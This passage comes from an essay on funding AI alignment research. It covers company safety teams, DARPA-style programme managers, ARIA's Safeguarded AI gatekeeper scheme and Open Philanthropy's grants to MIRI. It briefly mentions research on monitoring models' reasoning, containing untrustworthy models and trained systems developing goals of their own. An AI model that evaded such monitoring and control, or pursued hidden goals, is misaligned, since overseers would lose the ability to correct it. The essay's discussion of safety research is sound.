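Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda. The company still did a good deal of alignment research, including work on how to monitor models' written reasoning and why training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave more widely. Much of its public safety work appeared in the long documents that accompany new models.

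In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had also disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), although nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks. These teams work mainly on present models, so the changes provide little direct evidence about theoretical research, but they show how often a company can reorganise the people around a long project.

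OpenAI's leaders remain interested in the long-term problem. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！*, a Chinese news report on the essay, he concedes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, and thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more capable AI. He thus agrees with supporters of foundational work that this theory is missing, but expects AI systems to do much of the work of developing it.

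OpenAI mostly publishes more practical work. Its safety page listed nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity, protections for teenagers and a tool for stopping AI workloads. One described how the company detects misalignment in its strongest models. Judging by their titles, none was theoretical, though a news page is an incomplete record of a company's research.

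Google DeepMind has kept more theoretical research, so at least some foundational work can evidently continue inside a company competing to build advanced AI. Arb Research lists a group there that uses causal diagrams to study AI systems' incentives. It also lists Jonah Brown-Cohen, first author of the prover-estimator debate paper, among the company's safety researchers.

The company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has instead moved toward more practical work. Part of its earlier research used sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into features that people can understand. In 2025 the team reported that simpler methods did better on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues then argued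 against making the complete reverse-engineering of networks the main goal. They proposed starting with a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finding a proxy task on current models, and using the simplest method that works.

The team may have been exploring well when it tried an uncertain method, published disappointing results and changed course, much as Manso's explorer does after a failure. There is no evidence in that record that commercial pressure caused the change. But the new approach favours research that proves useful on today's models. Work that would explain networks only after years of seemingly useless progress will do badly on tasks that test for such usefulness, so someone else would have to fund it.

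Anthropic, where Leike now leads a team, had the widest range of alignment teams in Arb Research's list. One team traces the internal steps by which a model reaches an answer, which is closer to the ambitious kind of interpretability. Others test models for dangerous behaviour, study how to contain untrustworthy ones, or look for flaws in the company's own alignment methods. The published work is mostly experimental, and none of the 13 team names refers to theory.

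Arb Research estimates that safety teams made up less than 5% of employees at each of five leading AI companies. It also estimates that over 500 people in the industry work on improving models' behaviour by repeated adjustment, several times its highest estimate for the number of people doing the main lines of theoretical work.

### The case for and against working inside a company

Alignment researchers at an AI company can examine models before outsiders can, train new ones to test an idea, and ask the people who built them how they work. If an idea succeeds, colleagues can use it in the next model. OpenAI argues that responsible development requires much alignment work to be closely tied to building and releasing models. Working inside a company may be a decisive advantage for developing a theory of generalisation, which needs evidence from large training runs.

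It matters less for agent foundations or debate theory, where a researcher mostly needs time and good colleagues. In the same statement, which announced its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI leaves much of this work to outsiders and wants some of it to be "uncorrelated" with the companies' own. If every company relies on similar methods, those methods may fail everywhere at once, and a theorist who depends on one of the companies for a salary is badly placed to pursue research that assumes they will fail.

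Companies may also dislike what the research finds. A theorem showing that a training method will fail on stronger models could delay a product. At Bell Labs, for example, an engineer had built a telephone answering machine with magnetic recording by the mid-1930s, but AT&T kept it from the public for fear that people would use the telephone less if others could record their calls. Outsiders can have trouble learning of such decisions. When OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI would change it.

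Researchers no longer have to work for an AI company to get access to its models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The scheme has rules on publication, conflicts of interest and disputes. It is for evaluation, but a similar scheme could let a theorist funded elsewhere test a prediction on a frontier model. The theorist would still need the company's permission.

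### Which conditions of Bell Labs hold in a race

| Condition at Bell Labs | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A protected income that covered the cost of research | Mostly absent, since competitors can take customers and investors; Google has a large established business to draw on |
| A business broad enough to use unexpected results | Largely present, since one result about training could apply to every model a company sells |
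| Theorists close to engineers | Present for those theorists whom the companies employ |
| Managers who kept to a problem for many years | Doubtful, given how often OpenAI has reorganised |
| Results that outsiders could use | Partly present, since companies publish some work and keep some secret |

AI companies lack the conditions that allowed Bell Labs to be patient. AT&T could expect to still be running the telephone network in 20 years, so a discovery that took 20 years was still worth having. An AI company that falls a year behind may lose its customers and its best staff, and every chip it gives to long-term alignment is one it can't use to catch up. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki himself says no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. His warning is about the whole industry, and it is hard for one company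 to act on it alone.

Google DeepMind's position is the closest to Bell's, because its parent company earned large profits before the current AI race began. This may be part of why it still supports theoretical research, although one company is too little evidence to establish that, and Google is also in the race.

The race does give AI companies one motive to fund theory that AT&T lacked, because they may eventually be unable to release their strongest models unless they can show that the models are safe. AT&T could sell telephone calls without information theory. How much theory AI companies fund for this reason will depend on what counts as showing safety. If passing a set of tests is enough, they will fund tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards for the industry. Standards that required a company to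 explain why a model will behave well outside its tests would give every competitor the same reason to fund foundational work, and would not penalise the first to do so.

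## Agencies led by programme managers and grants to whole teams

AI companies can steer the alignment researchers they employ. Some government agencies also steer outside researchers, by giving a programme manager a budget, a deadline and the power to stop projects. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. More recently, charities and the American government have begun funding whole teams, each to solve one problem.

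### How a programme manager works

DARPA has no laboratories. It hires programme managers, mostly from universities, companies and the armed forces, for a few years at a time. A manager proposes a technical goal that nobody can yet reach and persuades the agency's leaders to fund it. The manager then picks teams, often several with rival approaches, and agrees milestones with them. A team's funding can be cut or increased depending on its progress. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, expected anyone proposing a programme to name the "exams" that would check its progress halfway and at the end.

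In the slide deck *ARPA*, Fuchs (2019) contrasts the freedom of Howard Hughes investigators with DARPA's approach of starting from a mission and keeping its staff involved throughout. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022) cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who thinks the model works largely because the person who designs the research also controls the money. If a plan turns out to be wrong in the fourth month, the manager can change it without going back to a committee.

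Pierre Azoulay, who led the Howard Hughes study, argues with Fuchs and other colleagues in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that this model suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. Performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and a nascent technology is still in the slow early stage. An innovation system is inefficient if good ideas don't get support from companies and ordinary funders.

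Alignment theory seems to meet all three conditions, since it has a mission, is young and has no customers. But an S-curve needs a measure of performance, such as the cost per watt of solar power. Nobody has proposed an equivalent measure of how well we understand what it means for an AI system to have a goal.

### What managers did at ARPA-E

Accounts of DARPA, like those of Bell Labs, favour successes, because people remember the internet and forget the programmes that led nowhere. Better data exist for its energy counterpart, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which made its first awards in the 2010 fiscal year. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), ARPA-E's programme directors serve renewable three-year terms and don't have to follow reviewers' scores when they recommend projects.

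Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to see what the directors did with this freedom. About half of the projects chosen between 2009 and 2015 had low review scores. The directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer championed them, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called "creative". For example, an agency that ranks by average score would put a proposal with scores of 9, 3 and 3 below one with three scores of 6, but an ARPA-E director could fund the lower-ranked proposal anyway.

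Overriding the reviewers did not significantly worsen the projects' short-term performance. This fits the evidence that reviewers' scores are unreliable, since ignoring an unreliable score does little harm. But the result doesn't show that the directors were good at spotting breakthroughs. ARPA-E was set up to produce a few transformative technologies, which may take decades to appear, and nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved.

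The directors could also abandon a project after funding it, or cut or extend its budget and timetable. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that the directors changed projects often, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to good. According to *ARPA-E can’t reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

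The power to stop projects is valuable if the manager can tell early which ones are failing. Suppose an agency has $30 million, each project costs $1 million a year for three years, and one in five succeeds. If every project runs to the end, the agency can afford ten projects and expects two successes. If managers can stop half of the failures after a year, the average project costs $2.2 million, so the agency can fund 13 or 14 projects and expects about 2.7 successes. But managers will also stop some projects that would have succeeded. In this example, if they stop more than about 31% of those, the agency would expect more successes from letting every project run to the end.

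The manager of a battery project can judge its progress after a year by measuring cost or capacity. A manager of alignment theory would more often have to guess, and slow projects that eventually succeed are especially likely to look like failures after a year.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copied the DARPA model. Its programme directors usually serve three years and may get two more. ARIA says in *Term-limited by design* (2026) that the deadline forces directors to cut projects that aren't working. Its main programme related to alignment, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad.

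The original aim was to get useful work out of powerful AI under mathematical guarantees of safety. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a power grid. People and AI first write a mathematical model of the grid, then a specification, such as a limit on how much the controller may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI must supply a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the controller meets the specification in the model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and only a controller whose certificate passes goes into use. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

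One kind of certificate gives every state of the modelled system a non-negative risk score and shows that, under the controller, the score never rises on average from one step to the next. If the system starts with a score of 1 and every dangerous state scores at least 100, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1%. Finding such a score may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The guarantee doesn't cover any way the real grid can fail that the model leaves out.

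The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theorists were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing models, specifications and certificates. The teams building software on that theory faced a decision after 12 months on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

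The machine-learning part never started. In June 2025, ARIA's *Phase 2* (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant, almost a third of the programme's budget, to set up a new organisation. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the agency decided to cancel it. Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised he could, but he quickly agreed to stop, as did the chief executive.

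In 2026, Dalrymple became an adviser after almost three years, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over. ARIA dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools. Another reason she gives for the change of course is that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand the effects of AI, starting with software that attackers can't break into.

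DARPA's HACMS programme, once led by ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, set a precedent for this. Its researchers proved mathematically that important pieces of software were free of exploitable errors. Attackers hired to break in failed to defeat the verified components, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

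At the start of December 2026, ARIA listed eight cybersecurity projects under *Safeguarded AI*, with £22 million between them, including work on the code on Android devices and on ways of containing AI agents. ARIA was also accepting proposals from teams that would work in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each system they verified. Its list of programme staff no longer included Ammann or any other programme director, and contained no explanation.

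The programme managers used their powers much as the model was designed to allow. They stopped an £18 million commitment that later developments had made outdated and moved the money within months, which a committee awarding ordinary grants would have found hard to do. But the programme has become narrower as alignment research. It began as an attempt to change how the world deploys powerful AI, and its work is now mainly checking what AI agents produce. Ammann sees the programme's role as monitoring how well alignment methods will work on more capable systems, which leaves others to solve that problem.

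Such a programme can fund theorists, but its goals may change before they finish their work. ARIA paid for a good deal of abstract mathematics, including a project by Vanessa Kosoy, who studies idealised learning agents. It now marks her project and several others in the theory group as closed, which may mean only that the contracts ran out. ARIA also promised at the handover not to change existing contracts for the mathematical tools. But the goals changed twice in about six months, and a theorist with a ten-year question can't count on the answer being needed for each new goal. Debate theory, for example, has already taken eight years, longer than any director at ARIA would normally serve.

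### Focused research organisations and X-Labs

Funders can also give a team a goal and then mostly leave the team alone. In a focused research organisation, scientists and engineers work together full-time on one well-defined problem for three to seven years, according to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*. This model suits work that is too large for a university laboratory, where students need papers of their own, and too far from a marketable product for a start-up.

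The Federation of American Scientists, which has long promoted focused research organisations, credits them with building the largest map of how drugs bind to their targets and cutting the cost of measuring proteins 27-fold. These early results are impressive, but the federation picked them as successes, and there is no comparison with what the same money would have done elsewhere. They are also tools and datasets, whose size and cost anyone can measure.

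In May 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted a version of this model, promising $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent teams that receive money as they reach milestones. The NSF wants the teams to produce technology ready for private investors, as well as papers and data. The topics so far are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, how genetic sequences lead to biological function, and the physical limits of computation. Alignment is not among them, but in September the agency asked the public to suggest more topics.

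The scheme resembles an earlier proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, but is smaller and closer to industry. *How X-Labs can unleash AI-driven scientific breakthroughs* called for 25 laboratories, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, at a total cost of $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion. At those rates, the NSF's average of $150 million a year would support three to 15 laboratories at a time. IFP also wanted some awards to go to basic science institutions, which would suit alignment theory better than the NSF's emphasis on technology that investors can use.

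Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs and previously worked at DARPA and two similar agencies, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he wanted to bet on teams instead of projects. Each selected team starts with a "phase zero" of about nine months, in which it works out what kind of organisation it should be and makes some technical progress. The team has to take the funder "from disbelief to doubt", a standard Russell describes with a phrase borrowed from DARPA.

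This is an easier test than success, and it suits a quantum device, where a rough prototype can show that the idea isn't absurd. It could also work for an alignment institute if the funder used the nine months to see how the team thinks and whether its members work well together. If the funder instead demanded a theorem, a team that wanted to keep its funding would choose an easy one, just as an early review pushed the explorers in Manso's model back to the known method.

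Russell also argues for variety, because nobody knows what the world will look like in ten years and optimising assumes that you know exactly what you want to build. This is a good argument for trying several kinds of institution, but it is harder to reconcile with paying by milestones, which also require someone to know what they want.

### Objections to the new schemes

According to Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*, some scientists objected to X-Labs because the money might come from cutting the NSF's existing divisions by as much as 30%. Philanthropic funding for alignment doesn't take money from university mathematics in this way, but in a small field a large grant to one institute can still leave less for everyone else.

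A team deciding whether to leave secure jobs may also find a promise of ten years of funding hard to believe, because it will look at how the funder has treated others. Ramzanali (2026), a former White House science official, writes in *Congress Should Break Up the National Science Foundation* that the NSF has ended or frozen more than a thousand grants on ideological grounds and has gone longer than ever before without a confirmed director.

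The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, criticises a separate competition called Moonshots and objects to who wins it. The Laude Institute, founded by the technology entrepreneur and investor Andy Konwinski, runs the competition, and the NSF contributed $17.25 million. Eight teams received $250,000 each and had six months to prepare for a round worth $10 million, with a demo day. Bak-Coleman likens this way of running science to a start-up accelerator.

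The competition allowed members of its selection committee to win. Bak-Coleman identified 13 academics on the committee who were likely to have applied, and eight of them were on teams that received money. The competition made 25 awards from 125 proposals, a success rate of about 20%, compared with at least 62% for these 13 people. The gap doesn't prove favouritism, since the members are eminent and some may have joined several proposals. But outsiders can't tell whether members won because of their eminence or their influence over the selection, which is reason enough to keep applicants off the committee.

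He also worries about what he calls industrial selection. A company can influence research without corrupting anyone by choosing which honest scientists get funded. The sugar industry might support earnest researchers who study exercise and obesity. An AI company or its investors could likewise fund sincere alignment researchers whose work happens to make products easier to sell, and the theorists who doubt those products would have less money.

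Alignment funders would find Bak-Coleman's first problem hard to avoid, because most people able to judge a theory team are potential members of one. Grants to whole teams make the problem worse. A few favours to friends do little harm among 50 small grants, but a funder who gives only two large ones may put a single circle in charge of the field's agenda. Coefficient's grant to Resolution carries this risk.

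### Which alignment problems suit these forms

A programme manager needs a goal that can be stated in advance and checked along the way. A focused research organisation needs one too, because its funder has to know when to close it. Some alignment problems fit this requirement much better than others.

| Problem | A goal someone could set today | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of a defined system, such as a grid controller | A proof that the chance of harm in a given model stays below a limit | A proof checker, and tests of the model against the real system |
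| Singular learning theory | Software that estimates λ reliably in very large networks | Estimates for networks whose λ is already known |
| Debate | A protocol that works without the stability condition, or a proof that none can | Checking the theorem, which leaves open how much it helps with real models |
| What an agent is | None that specialists agree on | No agreed test |

Safeguarded AI shows that a programme manager can handle the first kind of problem. A focused research organisation could reasonably build the software for singular learning theory. A manager could also fund several teams to work on the stability condition in debate, if someone else had decided that it was worth working on.

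The question of what an agent is can't be handled this way. If a manager asked for a definition within 18 months, a team could answer that an agent is any system whose behaviour maximises some measure of value. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but every system fits it, because one can always invent a measure that assigns a high value to whatever the system did and zero to anything else. Even a rock would count as an agent with the goal of lying still. The team would have met its milestone without learning anything about agents, and a better definition would need a test that nobody could have written into the contract.

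Such problems can become suitable for a programme later. Before 2016, a manager could hardly have commissioned a definition of a logical inductor, because most of the work was finding the right criterion. Once the criterion existed, anyone could ask a team to find a faster algorithm that meets it. A funder could then appoint programme managers, preferably two or three with different views and separate budgets, because in such a small field a single manager could end a whole line of research by misjudging it.

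## A funder's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed logical induction. In 2016, before MIRI had published the result, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed MIRI's mathematical work and found most of it unimpressive. It gave MIRI a modest grant anyway and a much larger one the next year. Open Philanthropy published its reasons, so anyone can compare its verdict with what happened over the following ten years.

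Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI quickly, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon rejected this assumption, and the institute turned to alignment. For years it mostly wrote for the public and co-hosted an annual conference. In 2013 it took its present name and made agent foundations its main work.

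### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. MIRI favoured results from newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

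Two of the funder's four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. The advisors were Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, mainly to judge how much progress MIRI had made.

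The fifth result, logical induction, received less scrutiny. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so no outside academic saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Finally, the advisors and the funder's staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

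Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In its summary of the discussion, Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done considerably more. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, so by this estimate its research was expensive. However, the five results were not its whole output, and the money also paid for other activities.

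The one clear exception was the paper on reasoning about one's own computations, whose only outside reviewer thought that few computer scientists could have written it. It belonged to an established field, the design of software that checks proofs, and had appeared at one of that field's conferences, so the reviewer could compare it with similar work. Such comparisons were much harder to make for a new definition of good reasoning.

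The advisors also generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others. But people who expect a subject to be valuable are also more likely to spend years on it, so his optimism is hard to interpret.

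MIRI had predicted this reception before the review, saying that whether or not it had made substantial progress, readers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the reviews were very weak evidence about its progress. Suppose the funder began with a 30% credence that MIRI had made substantial progress, and that a reviewer would be unimpressed 95% of the time if it hadn't. If a reviewer would also be unimpressed 90% of the time when it had, one unimpressed reviewer should lower the funder's credence only to 29%. If that figure were 50% instead of 90%, the credence should fall to 18%.

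An institute doing weak work could make the same prediction and be right, so the prediction's accuracy is not evidence that MIRI's work was good. It was a reason to be cautious about the review method, but Open Philanthropy had no better one. The staff could talk at length with MIRI and other safety researchers, but they were already doing that.

The funder considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of its funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. It decided against this because of doubts about the research. Staff thought they could defend any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000, partly because of what the amount would signal.

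Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI some money largely because its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk when hardly anyone else did, few people were qualified to judge its work, and ordinary funders were unlikely to support it if Open Philanthropy had misjudged it. The advisors also agreed that MIRI deserved some money for describing the alignment problem early and clearly. A smaller part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

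### Logical induction and one enthusiastic reader

A stronger case came sooner than the funder expected, when MIRI published "Logical Induction" in September 2016. A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices that no quick trading strategy can exploit without limit. To find such prices, the paper's algorithm simulates trading strategies. Each day it adds another strategy to its list, limits how much each one can lose, and combines all their orders into one. It then looks for prices at which the combined order can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. A theorem from topology guarantees that such prices exist, but simulating so many strategies takes far too long for practical use.

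In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one machine-learning researcher had reviewed this result very positively. This was a researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was also interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable standing and interest who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made other grants in AI safety.

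The funder was still sceptical after considering its advisors' opinions as a whole, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, the kind of bet that hits-based giving allows. It said it would not normally make a similar grant on the strength of one such review without the other reasons it already had for supporting MIRI. Even so, the grant gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, close to the amount the funder had rejected about 14 months earlier.

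One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence if a funder has asked many people. At least a dozen advisors and academics had already reviewed some of MIRI's work. If each had a one-in-ten chance of loving it regardless of its quality, there was about a 72% chance that at least one would. But the new reviewer was judging a different piece of work. None of the outside academics had seen logical induction in 2016, and the two people who had seen it were judging a presentation. The verdict may therefore have changed because the 2016 reviewers lacked context, or because MIRI had since finished a better paper.

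### Larger grants and unpublished research

The later grants were larger, although the funder's published view of the research hardly changed.

| Year | Amount | Term | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Past contributions and uncertainty about a negative review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's combined judgments |
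| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee's combined judgments |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. The 2019 figure, from Good Ventures, includes money added that November. In its notes on the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and had left the amount to its committee for effective altruism support. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. A new partner, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, was to provide part of the last grant. When Open Philanthropy ended the partnership, other donors replaced his share, and MIRI still received the full amount.

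All this funding was general support, so MIRI could spend it on something other than the research that had impressed the reviewer. MIRI was already starting new lines of research alongside agent foundations (MIRI, 2017). The new programme looked for a way to build alignable AI that did not depend on the usual machine-learning methods, and it became MIRI's largest focus. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI explained that it would no longer share its research by default because it feared that publishing could help others build dangerous AI sooner.

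Secrecy made MIRI's research even harder for a funder to evaluate, since nobody could have sent most of the new work to eight academics, as Open Philanthropy had done with earlier work in 2016. According to Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, secrecy also made the research harder to do. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he recalls that secretive work left him somewhat burned out and that he found it hard to see how such work would ever affect the world. He also thought the lack of outside feedback slowed the work considerably, though some colleagues disagreed.

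In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new programme had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the programme or turned to something else.

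MIRI was right to stop after trying an untested method for three years without much success. But exploratory research benefits a field most when others can learn from it, and MIRI had kept most of the details private, so another institute could have repeated the same failure without knowing it.

Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, but it published some and considered two pieces from 2020 especially interesting. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A person's notebook, for example, could count as part of the person or of their environment. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", developed with Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. This matters for any agent that is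 part of a world too complicated for it to model completely.

### How the agent foundations team lost its home

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now the institute's top priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. At the end of June, the agent foundations team left MIRI.

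Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and championed it within MIRI, but they no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping the team as an independent group whose donations MIRI would receive and administer separately. MIRI's leaders eventually chose to part ways with the team, though they praised its work.

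Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had left MIRI with enough reserves to go without a public fundraiser until late 2025, so a lack of money did not force the decision. One reader of MIRI's announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not also support research for people to do during the pause. Another reader, who was helping the team find a new home, at first thought the split was a bad mistake. After talking to the researchers, this reader decided that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than working for an organisation that had little hope for its research. However, the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

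In August 2024, Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year on MIRI's decision, then on applying for grants and jobs, and still had no funding. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue his research on when an AI system that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is hard because the system must trust something whose behaviour it can't predict in detail, just as people would have to trust a very capable AI.

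Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website for regular donations, because he preferred support from people who valued his work to repeatedly justifying it in grant applications. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to earn a salary. At $50 a month each, he would need 167 supporters to earn $100,000 a year, which is probably more than the number of people in the world who work full-time on agent foundations.

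By September 2026, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were working together again at Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists him and Kaarel Hänni as the other members. The team is studying what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and whether game theory needs better foundations. It plans to hire more researchers and to find out whether AI can speed up its work.

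Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, which doubted agent foundations in 2016, is therefore funding it again. This does not show that its view has changed, because the grant covers a large institute with several lines of research and the announcement does not mention agent foundations.

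### Whether the 2016 verdict was right

A sceptic can point out that events have so far gone much as the advisors feared. They thought agent foundations would be least useful if deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. Halfway through that period, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, and no company uses a logical inductor to build or check one. Soares and Yudkowsky, who believed in the work more than almost anyone, also stopped expecting it to produce useful results in time. If the people with the most context eventually agreed with the reviewers on this point, the reviewers' main problem can't have been a lack of context.

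The sceptic can also question what the later grants achieved. The one enthusiastic review led to a much larger commitment, and much of the money probably went to a programme that MIRI abandoned. The same money could have supported several other groups. But the abandoned programme isn't evidence against agent foundations, because it was separate work with a different aim. Gillen also doubts that his team's research will help much if superintelligence arrives soon, but he says the same about most AI safety work.

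On the favourable reading, the reviewers judged the work too soon, when they had only a presentation of its best result. A leading machine-learning researcher thought highly of that result once it was available to read. The reviewers had also disagreed sharply about an unpublished draft by Kosoy on a way of approximating answers to hard computations. In 2020 an academic journal published what appears to be a revised version, co-written with Appel. The researcher's opinion and the journal publication count against the comparison with an unsupervised student, though they don't prove that the work matters for alignment.

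Work on the ideas has also continued since the posts ended. Gillen wants his team to build on logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, and ARIA later funded a project by Kosoy. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for about 35 places at a third agent foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Gillen also counts *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which described how training could produce a system with goals of its own, as part of the tradition. Researchers at AI companies have since tested real models for related behaviour. The paper is probably the best example of the tradition influencing practical work, though it contains much less mathematics than the results the funder reviewed.

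Survival is still a weak test of value. In a small field, a few committed people can keep an idea going for a long time, and three of the five people on the new team came from the old one. It would be better evidence if researchers with no ties to MIRI used the ideas to predict something about a real AI system.

In hindsight, the review was less accurate about the institute's progress than about the relevance of its research. Some of the work was better than most of the 2016 reviewers thought, but it still hasn't helped anyone make an AI system safer. The advisors' strongest claim was about a world in which AI advanced quickly through deep learning. If AI progress slows, or governments agree on a long pause, the same research could prove much more useful.

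One institute is not enough to estimate how often reviewers wrongly dismiss good theory, or how often they are right and the money is wasted. MIRI is also unusual because it was well known and found other donors. A less famous group with the same reviews might have closed in 2016, and nobody would now know whether its ideas deserved more support.

### Support for an institute and support for its researchers

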